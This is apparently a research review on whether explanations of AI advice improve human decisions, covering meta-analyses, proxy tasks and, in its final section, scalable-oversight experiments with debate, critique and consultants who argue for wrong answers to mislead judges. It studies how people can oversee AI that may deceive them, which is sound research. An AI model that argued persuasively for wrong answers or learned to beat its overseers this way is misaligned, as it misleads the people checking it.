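Showing people the model's calculation also made them worse at correcting a glaring mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants had just guessed the model's price, and those who understood the model best may have anchored on a figure that was too high. In the third experiment, people gave their own estimates before seeing the model, and the effect disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step,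 so guessing first cannot be the whole cause. Warning people that the apartment's layout was unusual removed the effect. All this evidence on mistakes comes from three unusual apartments, two of them invented.

### How many explanation methods would settle it

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. A trial that waits to see which patients die takes years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size. But a treatment can improve the surrogate and still harm patients. In the late 1980s, an American trial tested drugs for irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of death after a heart attack. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who did not.

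In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid surrogate requires. It must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. In symbols, with Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which drug the patient took should not help predict the outcome. Likewise, people with equal simulation scores should decide equally well whichever explanation they saw. The meal experiments appear to violate this condition, because examples and ingredient lists led to equal simulation scores but unequal detection of wrong advice. However, different people did the simulation and decision tasks, so only the group averages can be compared. A direct test would require giving both tasks to the same people, and the apartment experiments illustrate the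 risk that one task would affect the other.

Later statisticians avoided this by collecting many trials, estimating each treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the outcome, and checking whether the two effects are correlated. The equivalent for explanations is to check, across explanation methods, whether those that most improve prediction also most improve decisions. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposes the same kind of comparison for computed scores, checking whether the scores rank methods in the same order as the methods' effects on users' accuracy.

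This correlation is easy to confuse with one across people. Attentive participants will probably do better at both tasks, which would produce a correlation across people even if every explanation were worthless. A designer choosing between explanation methods needs the correlation across methods, and the number of methods in a study limits how much it can show about that, however many people take part.

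With only two methods, the correlation between proxy results and decision results must be +1 or −1, or undefined if the methods tie, as examples and ingredient lists did on simulation accuracy. A reversal between two methods is weak evidence against a proxy. If the true correlation were 0.7, which would make the proxy quite useful, the proxy and the decision task would still rank two randomly chosen methods in opposite orders about a quarter of the time. With a worthless proxy, this would happen half the time.

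Five methods are little better. Across Hase and Bansal's five, the gains in forward and counterfactual simulation have a correlation of −0.38, with a 95% interval from about −0.95 to 0.75. Their data therefore cannot establish whether two proxies agree with each other, let alone with a decision. The interval around an observed correlation of 0.7 narrows slowly:

| Explanation methods | 95% interval |
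|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 40 | 0.50 to 0.83 |

More recent experiments have not settled whether proxy tasks predict how people decide. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. The 166 participants in the main analyses predicted how often and on which images the classifier would be right, and rated their trust and satisfaction. The researchers also computed seven formal scores for each method. Participants predicted most accurately with one method, Grad-CAM, while another had the best formal scores, and the ratings did not differ significantly between methods. Participants did not make any decisions with the classifier's help.

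A study that could show whether proxy tasks predict how people decide would test about 20 explanation methods on both a prediction task and a decision task, drawing cases from the same large pool. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one task and one method, so that neither task could affect the other. Each task would also need a group that sees no explanations. The AI should be wrong on half of the cases, so that people can't do well on the prediction task by guessing the correct answer, and so that there are enough errors to measure over-reliance.

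Each method also needs enough people, because noise in the estimates pulls the observed correlation towards zero. Suppose the methods' true effects vary by 3 percentage points in each task, and scores spread as widely as in the loan experiment. A true correlation of 0.9 would then appear as about 0.7 with 100 people per method in each task, and as about 0.42 with 25.

Testing 20 explanation methods with 100 people per method on each task, prediction and decision, would take 4,000 participants, plus the groups without explanations. At £3 each, a typical fee for a short online experiment, the 4,000 would cost £12,000. Building the 20 methods for one AI system and preparing the cases would probably cost more. Researchers could use the results to estimate how large a gain in prediction has to be before it signals a gain in decisions, which would be more useful to a designer than the correlation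 itself. The answer might hold only for similar tasks, just as a surrogate that works for one class of drug can fail for another.

### Trust and understanding are proxies too

As a proxy for a decision, a questionnaire takes less effort to run than forward simulation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether highlighted images gave enough information to understand a model's decision, and whether they trusted its classification. Such ratings show which explanations people like, but a researcher who uses them to choose an explanation for a decision assumes that the better-liked one works better.

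There is little direct evidence on that assumption. In the meal decisions, people preferred the explanations that were worse for catching wrong advice. In the first apartment experiment, people were more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Both comparisons involve only two methods at a time, so they are as limited as the evidence on simulation.

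Other studies compare two proxies, ratings and simulation scores. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted whether people simulated correctly. On film reviews, an explanation rated 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. They note that this does not rule out a link. The range includes a gain of 5 points per step, which would be a strong link.

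*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why ratings sometimes track performance and sometimes don't. In the study, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves, with highlights meant to mark the part of each curve that determined the answer. The highlights were exactly right for one group and shifted for the other three, so that they overlapped the relevant part by 85%, 70% or 55%. Average accuracy was 69% with the exact highlights and 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% with the shifted ones, in that order, compared with 50% for guessing.

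At 55% overlap, 37% of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw perfect highlights. Ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with perfect highlights, but mostly near zero in the others. People may be able to judge their own understanding only when the explanation is correct. If so, ratings would be least reliable when the explanation is faulty, which is when a warning is most needed. But the analysis was exploratory, and with about 50 people per group, each correlation could be off by nearly 0.3 in either direction.

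Ratings are a direct measure when the question is about users' attitudes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that people may be more willing to adopt a simple model. If two systems produce equally good decisions, the one people will use is the better choice. A questionnaire, however, can only forecast use.

### When prediction is the job

Baer and colleagues accept that simulation may not predict performance on decisions, but defend it as a minimum requirement. If people cannot predict an AI from its explanations under controlled conditions, with nothing else to go on, the explanations are unlikely to improve real decisions. In their own study, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers even with perfect highlights, so more than half had not learned to use the explanation reliably in a short session.

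That argument is sound for explanations meant to teach people how a model works, but weaker for explanations that expose an error in a single case. A user who sees bacon listed for a plate of beets has good reason to distrust the advice, even if they can't predict what the AI will say about the next plate. An explanation that exposes such errors well might still fail a simulation test.

For some users, predicting the model is the real task. Field workers may need to apply a decision rule from memory, which they can do if they can simulate it. A developer needs to anticipate which inputs will make a model fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this when they saw that their model overvalued bathrooms and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit that flaw. Kares and colleagues recruited graduates in information and communication technology partly because they may one day assess classifiers,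 which is close to the study's task of estimating a classifier's accuracy. Participants' estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average with Grad-CAM, compared with 20 and 21 for the other two methods. The study had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped.

People can predict a model well without understanding it. Of the 23 people who predicted well with Baer and colleagues' perfect highlights, 12 described the AI's rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words. Not knowing the rule matters little to someone who only has to predict the model, but someone who has to repair it needs the right rule.

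A developer who can predict a model's output perfectly can still make a bad decision about the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome Y that is unrelated to X₂. The first feature is the outcome contaminated by the second, so X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model recovers Y by adding the two features, which gives them equal weight. A developer could predict this model perfectly by doing the same addition. But a developer who took the weight on X₂ as a sign that the model relied on something irrelevant, and removed X₂, would make the model worse.

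The same thing can happen with real features. If a disease depends on blood pressure, and normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may adjust for age even though age does not predict the disease on its own. Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the problem an explanation is meant to solve and test methods against known answers to it. For debugging, this could mean giving developers some models with planted faults and some without, then counting the faults they find and the sound models they break.

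## What do the pooled results say about explanations and accuracy?

Adding explanations to AI advice raises people's accuracy by about 0.09 standard deviations on average, and by less in the better-run studies. Hardly any single experiment is large enough to detect an effect that small, so the figure comes from meta-analysis.

The usual method is a random-effects meta-analysis. It assumes that each study has its own true effect, because tasks, people and AI systems differ, and it estimates the average of those effects. Each study's result counts in proportion to its weight:

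weight = 1 / (v + h²)

Here v is the variance that comes from testing a limited number of people, and h is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. With 50 people per group, v is about 0.04, and with 500 it is about 0.004. If every study had the same true effect, h would be zero and the larger study would count ten times as much as the smaller one. If h is 0.2, it counts only 1.8 times as much, because even a study that measured its effect perfectly would cover only one of many settings. Small studies therefore keep much of their influence, and their flaws still affect the pooled result. Statisticians call the variation in true effects heterogeneity and often report it as I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error does not explain.

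### Explained advice against no help and against advice alone

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, in which every decision was either right or wrong. Advice with explanations raised accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), based on about 4,589 people. Adding explanations to the advice raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations compared with advice alone (0.01 to 0.16), based on 7,706 people.

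If scores have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, as in the invented loan experiment, these gains are 8.3 points and 1.4 points. The interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.2 to 2.6 points, so a bank with 10,000 applications a year could expect between 16 and 260 more correct decisions from adding explanations. The conversion depends heavily on the standard deviation, which was only 5 or 6 points in Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task. An effect of 0.09 there would be half a point.

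An earlier meta-analysis showed the same pattern. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that AI with explanations improved performance overall, but they found no effect of explanations compared with AI predictions alone. They had only nine articles, and Haag attributes the null result to that small number. The two analyses share some articles, and Haag took missing standard deviations from the earlier one, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent analyses would give.

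### What the average conceals

The effect of adding an explanation varies around the average of 0.09. For the comparison with advice alone, I² was 50%. If the 68 comparisons in the pool had similar sample sizes, that figure and the width of the interval imply an h (the standard deviation of true effects) of about 0.2. True effects would then range from about −0.3 to 0.5, and an added explanation would have roughly a one in three chance of making decisions worse.

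Most of this variation comes from five unusual comparisons. When Haag removed them, I² fell to 15% and the average changed only slightly, to 0.10. Haag suggests that differences in context produced the unusual results. The choice of items is another possible source of variation. On the earlier assumption that an explanation's effect varies by 15 percentage points from item to item, the estimate from a study with 24 items would typically differ from the average over all possible items by 3.1 points. With a standard deviation of 16 points, that is an error of 0.19, about as large as h. Studies could therefore disagree this much because researchers picked different loans or reviews, even if the explanations, people and type of task were the same.

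The type of explanation does not account for the variation either. Feature-based explanations had a significant average effect of 0.11, while similar examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) did not. But the intervals for examples and counterfactuals extended more than 0.2 on either side, and a direct test found no significant difference between the three types (p = .49). Haag favors the view that an explanation helps when its form suits the mental work of the task, so the same list of features might help with one decision and distract from another, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

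### The effect in better-run studies

Haag also graded each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. Studies lost marks if, for instance, they did not describe how they assigned people to groups, or dropped participants after assigning them. The last column of this table again assumes a standard deviation of 16 points.

| Studies comparing explained advice with advice alone | Effect | 95% interval | Percentage points |
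|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 1.4 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.8 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 1.8 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 4.5 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 | 1.1 |

The effect differed significantly between the three levels of risk of bias (p = .02), which is a reason to suspect that 0.09 is too high. But the evidence is weak. Only four studies were at high risk, and they supplied nine of the 68 comparisons. In the comparison with no help, the pattern was reversed, with an effect of 0.62 in studies at low risk and 0.37 in those with some concerns, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Haag was also generous with the low-risk label, giving it to studies whose only fault was the lack of a published plan, because few researchers in this field publish one. Some of those studies may have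 reported their results selectively.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. For studies with some concerns, the reported p-value is .02, but the interval beside it, −0.04 to 0.25, includes zero and implies a p-value of about .13. In the comparison with no help, the text gives p = .06 for the same group, but the interval in the table implies about .10. These errors do not affect the main estimates, but the claim that studies with some concerns showed a significant benefit is unreliable.

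The main interval is probably too narrow as well. Many studies tested several explanations, so they contributed several comparisons that share the same AI, items and pool of participants. Haag corrected for shared control groups but otherwise treated the comparisons as independent. This is the same clustering problem as before, except that the clusters are studies rather than people. If the true standard error were 20% larger than the reported one, the pooled effect would no longer be significant.

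How large the effect could be matters more than whether the estimate of 0.09 is significant. Without the high-risk studies, the 90% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.13, well inside limits of ±0.2. Nobody set those limits in advance, but the data are hard to reconcile with an average benefit of 0.2, which would be 3.2 points in the loan experiment. They distinguish much less well between an average benefit of 0 and one of 1 point.

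### Studies that the pool leaves out

The selection of studies limits what the 0.09 applies to. Haag excluded 82 reports because they had no suitable control group, three times as many as the 27 that remained. Haag excluded another 47 because the same participants worked under several kinds of support, and what people learn in one condition can carry over to the next. That is a sound reason, but researchers often use within-participant designs when participants are scarce, so the exclusion probably removed many of the studies with doctors and other professionals.

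Haag also excluded 15 reports in which people predicted the AI's output, so the estimate does not mix proxy tasks with decisions. Another 19 were excluded because people saw no explanation during the task, though in some of them people saw one afterwards, as a lesson for the next case. Explanations may well be more useful for teaching than for helping with the case at hand, but the pooled estimate cannot show this. It also excludes tasks in which people estimate a value on a scale, such as the price of an apartment.

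Some advice-only groups saw only the AI's answer, while others, such as those in Bansal and colleagues' study, also saw a confidence score. The score leaves less for an explanation to add, so combining the two kinds of comparison makes the result harder to interpret.

### People with AI against the better of the two

A larger meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

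Explanations made no detectable difference. The shortfall was −0.25 in conditions with explanations and −0.21 in those without. The gain over people alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to spend less effort on explanations and more on things like how people and AI divide the work.

These results are compatible with Haag's small positive effect because the two analyses make different comparisons. Haag compared explanations with advice alone within each study, so both groups worked on the same task with the same AI and differed in whether they saw an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and those experiments also differed in their tasks, AI systems and participants. Their comparison is also too imprecise to detect an effect of 0.09. If the groups of effect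 sizes with and without explanations were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between 0.62 and 0.65 would run from about −0.20 to 0.14. The evidence therefore gives little support to the advice to move on from explanations, though the advice may be right for other reasons.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone made a much larger difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments that used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. For identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are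 good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

This matters for explanations because one of their common effects is to make people agree with the AI more. Suppose that an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice alike by r percentage points, and that the AI is right on a share a of the items. In a choice between two answers, the gains on the items it gets right and the losses on the rest add up to:

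change in accuracy = r × (2a − 1)

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a 2.4-point rise in how often people accept its advice would produce the pooled gain of 1.4 points, even if nobody became better at judging that advice. The same rise would produce no gain if the AI were right half the time. A positive average across studies may therefore reflect the accuracy of the AI systems that researchers chose. Haag could not examine this because most studies did not report the necessary information or differed too little.

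### Do explanations work when people get feedback?

The experiments in these pools may have given people little chance to learn from explanations. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded how the experiments were run in the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. In the typical study, people attended one session, judged a median of 30 items without any practice, and never learned whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback, which tells people the correct answer, usually after every item.

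Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in conditions with and without feedback. Synergy is the performance of people working with AI relative to that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
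| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Berger and colleagues conclude from the striking contrast in the first row that explanations increase synergy only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because someone who sees a list of features and then learns that the AI was wrong can begin to notice which lists accompany mistakes. The direction of the result also stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics of the experiments, one at a time.

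However, the figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. The paper's list of studies with feedback contains five papers that used explanations. Berger and colleagues have 172 effect sizes with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues' table has 142, and this difference is unexplained.

None of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random. Experiments with feedback and explanations had better results than experiments with explanations alone, but this comparison cannot establish that feedback caused the improvement, because the few experiments with both had other advantages. For example, they include Bansal and colleagues' three tasks, where human and AI accuracy were closely matched, which makes synergy easier to achieve.

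A stronger objection comes from experiments that gave everyone feedback and varied the explanations at random. If the table showed causal effects, explanations would add about 0.3 for people who get feedback. In Bansal and colleagues' tasks, they added 0.02 on average, and the upper end of the interval was 0.18. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), another of the five papers, compared people who had no AI, AI predictions alone, or predictions with explanations. Predictions tended to help, but adding explanations did not improve decisions further. So two of the few papers behind the encouraging figure found no benefit from explanations themselves, and their good results came from the AI's advice.

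Feedback could still help in ways that these averages don't show, because most studies report accuracy over the whole session, which mixes early items with later ones. In three studies with data for each item, Berger and colleagues found that people learned over time to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals.

An experiment could settle whether feedback changes the effect of explanations, at moderate cost, by randomly assigning people to four groups, with or without feedback and with or without explanations. The figures in the table imply an interaction of about 0.5, which a study with 130 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting. If the true interaction were 0.2, the study would need nearly 800 people per group for the same chance.

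### Two experiments from 2026

New experiments are mostly too small to change the pooled estimate, but they show more clearly how explanations affect people's use of advice. Two from 2026 differ in almost every other respect:

| | Written explanations | Feature explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Income level; whether a student passes | Whether a car costs more than $15,000 |
| People in the groups compared | 80 and 80 | 102 and 98 |
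| Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Power to detect an effect of 0.09 | 9% | 10% |
| AI accuracy | About 70% | 50% |
| Feedback after each item | Yes | No |

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations with 320 people. The language model GPT-4o made each prediction and wrote three explanations for it, one neutral, one mildly persuasive and one extremely persuasive. Each participant judged 20 cases, seeing the predictions either alone or with one kind of explanation, and learned after each case whether the answer was right.

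The researchers predicted that persuasive explanations would lower accuracy. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the four conditions (p = .44), but with 80 people per condition they could have missed a benefit or harm several times larger than the pooled estimate. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = .03). The test statistic implies an effect of about 0.45, but an effect had to reach about 0.41 to be significant after the correction for multiple comparisons, so the true effect is probably smaller than the estimate.

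The increase in agreement came at least as much from wrong predictions as from right ones. That analysis was exploratory, but it would explain why accuracy did not change visibly. Under the formula above, a 5-point rise in agreement with an AI that is right 70% of the time would raise accuracy by only 2 points. If scores varied as much as in the loan experiment, this would be an effect size of 0.125, far below what the study could detect. Marusich and colleagues also found that people took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only after the full text had appeared.

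The experiment on car prices used a more common kind of explanation, which showed how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge 12 cars, with or without these explanations. People judged each car, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input so that it was right on only half the cars. At that level, agreeing with it more cannot raise accuracy, so the design is useful for studying over-reliance, but we can learn little from it about how much a good system would help.

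Matschak and colleagues report that, overall, people who found the AI more transparent were more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to hold it responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more of these harmful switches. Once the analysis controlled for both attitudes, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to make such switches.

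The weakness is that the researchers randomised the explanations but only measured how transparent people found the AI. Someone inclined to trust computers may rate an AI as clear, competent and responsible, and also follow its mistakes, without the explanation causing either. The randomised comparison found much smaller effects. Explanations had a correlation of 0.105 with harmful switches and 0.039 with helpful ones, equivalent to about 0.21 and 0.08 standard deviations, and neither differs significantly from zero. Together they imply that explanations lowered final accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 1.4. The data are compatible with both the pooled estimate and a modest harm.

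### Written explanations from current models

Most of the pooled evidence predates today's language models. Vaccaro and colleagues included studies only up to June 2023. Haag's search terms and selection rules focused on feature weights, counterfactuals and similar examples. An estimate of 0.09 for those methods is therefore only a reasonable starting guess for written explanations.

Written reasons could be more helpful or more harmful than a list of feature weights. They are easier to read and can add new facts, a case that Guo and colleagues' proof about ideal reasoners does not cover. But a language model can also write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. The explanations that Marusich and colleagues tested added no outside documents, and the model they used, GPT-4o, is now old. They also gave the same prompts to newer models and compared the texts and the accuracy of the predictions.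 They did not expect very different results, but they did not test the new texts on people.

The few randomised results on written explanations are mixed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points, an effect of about 0.25 given the spread of scores in that study. Bansal and colleagues' written arguments on law school admission questions had an effect of 0.06, and Marusich and colleagues found no significant change. All three results are consistent with a true effect of 0.09 and with one twice as large.

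The newest meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and uses AI agents to search for studies and extract their data. It found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = .002). This differs from the earlier finding that explanations made no difference, but both findings are limited because they come from comparing different experiments with one another. *AutoAnalysis* also tested many such features without correcting for their number, and the paper treats the results as exploratory. Gains were also larger where the AI was better than people, which was mainly in decision tasks. If researchers add explanations more often in those tasks, explanations could be associated with larger gains even if they had no effect.

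Better models will also change what a gain in accuracy means. If a written explanation raises acceptance of correct and incorrect advice alike by 2.4 points, accuracy rises by 1.4 points with an AI that is right 80% of the time and by about 2.2 points with one that is right 95% of the time. Future studies could therefore find larger benefits from explanations simply because the AI is right more often, even if people are still just as likely to accept its mistakes.

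## Does assistance help people oversee AI they cannot easily check?

In most of the pooled experiments, people could form some opinion of a case without the AI. Oversight of answers beyond the overseer's knowledge is harder to study, because researchers need to know the right answer to score the overseer.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested a design that deals with this problem. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed it in 2021 as "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task at which the AI is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people use the AI to answer as well as they can, without help from the experts, who only mark the answers at the end. Assistance that brings non-experts close to expert accuracy might also work on questions that no expert can answer.

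Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they needed no experts during the experiment. One set came from school, university and professional exams. The other, from the QuALITY dataset, tested people on a story of about 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to search. Participants could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
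|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, a result called synergy. The sample was tiny, with four people per task answering 100 questions unaided and a different 100 with the AI. Even if the four answers to a question carried no more information than one, the 95% intervals for the gain over unaided people would run from about 5 to 31 points on the exams and from 15 to 41 on the stories. Those intervals cover uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of people. Bowman and colleagues also excluded a fifth person from each task because the two scored 84% and 89% unaided and so did not need the AI. The design justifies excluding them, but the result therefore applies only to people who need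 help.

Assistance also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. On 84 of those questions, the participants' combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of these answers were right. Such overconfidence is a problem for oversight because an overseer who is almost certain has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

### Debate and critique

In a chat, the person has to find the weak points in the AI's answer. Researchers have proposed two kinds of assistance that take over some of that work. Irving and colleagues suggested debate in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The proposal depends on refuting a lie being easier than telling one convincingly. If it is, training AI systems to win debates would train them to tell the truth. In critique, a second AI system lists flaws in the first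 one's answer, and the person decides which are real.

The best-known critique experiment tested CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in AI-written code. According to the summary in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A company that wanted only to find as many real bugs as possible would have had little reason to include a person.

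### Three debate experiments with conflicting results

Human experiments on debate have mostly used the QuALITY stories, with conflicting results. For the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and each picked supporting extracts. Judges then had 90 seconds to search the story and choose an answer. They were given the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with both the extracts and the arguments.

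A follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a written rebuttal to each argument, gave judges up to five minutes and let them abstain.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used live debates instead. Judges saw only the short quotations from the story that debaters chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. They could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate. The comparison condition was "consultancy", in which the judge talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

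| | One round | Two rounds | Live debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 freelancers, the better half of 32 | 19 people, mostly student debaters |
| Access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes | Quotations only |
| Judges' incentive | 40 cents per right answer | Bonus or deduction, by confidence | Place on a leaderboard |
| Comparison | Extracts without arguments | Extracts without arguments | One expert, wrong half the time |
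| Accuracy in the comparison | 72–74% | 81% or 83% | 74% |
| Accuracy with debate | 68–72% | 78% or 83% | 84% |

The one-round figures depend on how the researchers picked the wrong answer. The two-round figures leave out abstentions, and the higher number in each pair comes from a payment scheme that rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure.

### Power, task design or skill

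Low power cannot explain the one-round null result. In each condition, three workers judged each of about 1,470 questions, giving about 4,400 answers per condition. Arguments lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 points either side. Even if clustering doubled that margin, the interval would still exclude a 2-point benefit for questions like these.

The two-round experiment was much less precise. Its reported statistics imply that the analysis covered only 13 judges. If chance alone made a judge's scores with and without arguments differ by 8 points, the study had 80% power only for effects of about 7 points or more. It therefore adds little to the one-round result beyond showing that rebuttals did not produce a dramatic improvement.

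The positive result is fragile. Judges were right in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies, a difference of 10.5 percentage points (p = .04). The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 21 points, and a study of this size has 80% power only for differences of about 14 points or more. The test also treats all 250 judgements as independent, although 19 people made them and some were much more accurate than others. The best two judges were right in all 36 of their debates. If clustering increased the variance by just 7%, the result would no longer be significant. Michael and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add robustness checks. They also introduced consultancy four months into data collection, by which time the set of debaters had changed.

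But the experiments tested different things, which probably explains more of the conflict than statistical power does. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story and read the extracts, so most found the right answer without any arguments, and arguments could help only by adding to that evidence. Michael and colleagues' judges began at 50–50, and without debate they relied on an expert assigned to mislead them half the time. Arguments may add nothing when judges already have good evidence, while an opposing debater protects judges who depend on a possibly dishonest expert. Another positive result, reported by Khan and colleagues in 2024, fits this explanation. People who judged debates between language models about QuALITY stories they could not read were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor a debate.

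*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an experiment with an AI judge, helps separate the benefit of having an opponent from the benefit of rebuttal. It included a "double consultancy", in which the judge receives a case for each answer but neither side responds to the other.

| Judge hears | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
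| Two consultants, one per answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of that gain on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. One-turn debates worked as well as two-turn debates.

Michael and colleagues favour another possible explanation, the skill of the debaters. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The researchers infer that better debaters make debate more useful and consultancy more dangerous, but the direct test of that interaction is weak. Judges did 10.5 points better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were human experts, and 2 points worse when they were GPT-4, but the interval for the difference between those figures runs from −4 to 29 points. It is also unclear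 whether Parrish and colleagues' writers lacked skill. They earned bonuses when judges chose their answer, and in the two-round study, reviewers who had read the stories rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

A single experiment could resolve much of this by keeping the judges, stories and debaters the same and varying only whether the judge receives verified quotations, a case for each answer, a full debate, or one consultant. Detecting a 5-point difference when accuracy is around 80% would take about 1,000 judgements per condition, before allowing for clustering. That is more than six times the number of human debates Michael and colleagues collected.

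Accuracy also doesn't show how poorly some of these judges scored under the study's scoring rule. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Someone who always answers 50–50 and stops at once scores −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Most judges in consultancies picked the right answer, but confident mistakes lowered their average score below what they would have got by answering 50–50 at once.

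### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Debaters and consultants argue for wrong answers because a researcher tells them to, but Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested assistance on mistakes that an AI system had made by itself. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini, and three trained fact-checkers voted on whether each sentence was accurate. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran this AI fact-checker 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

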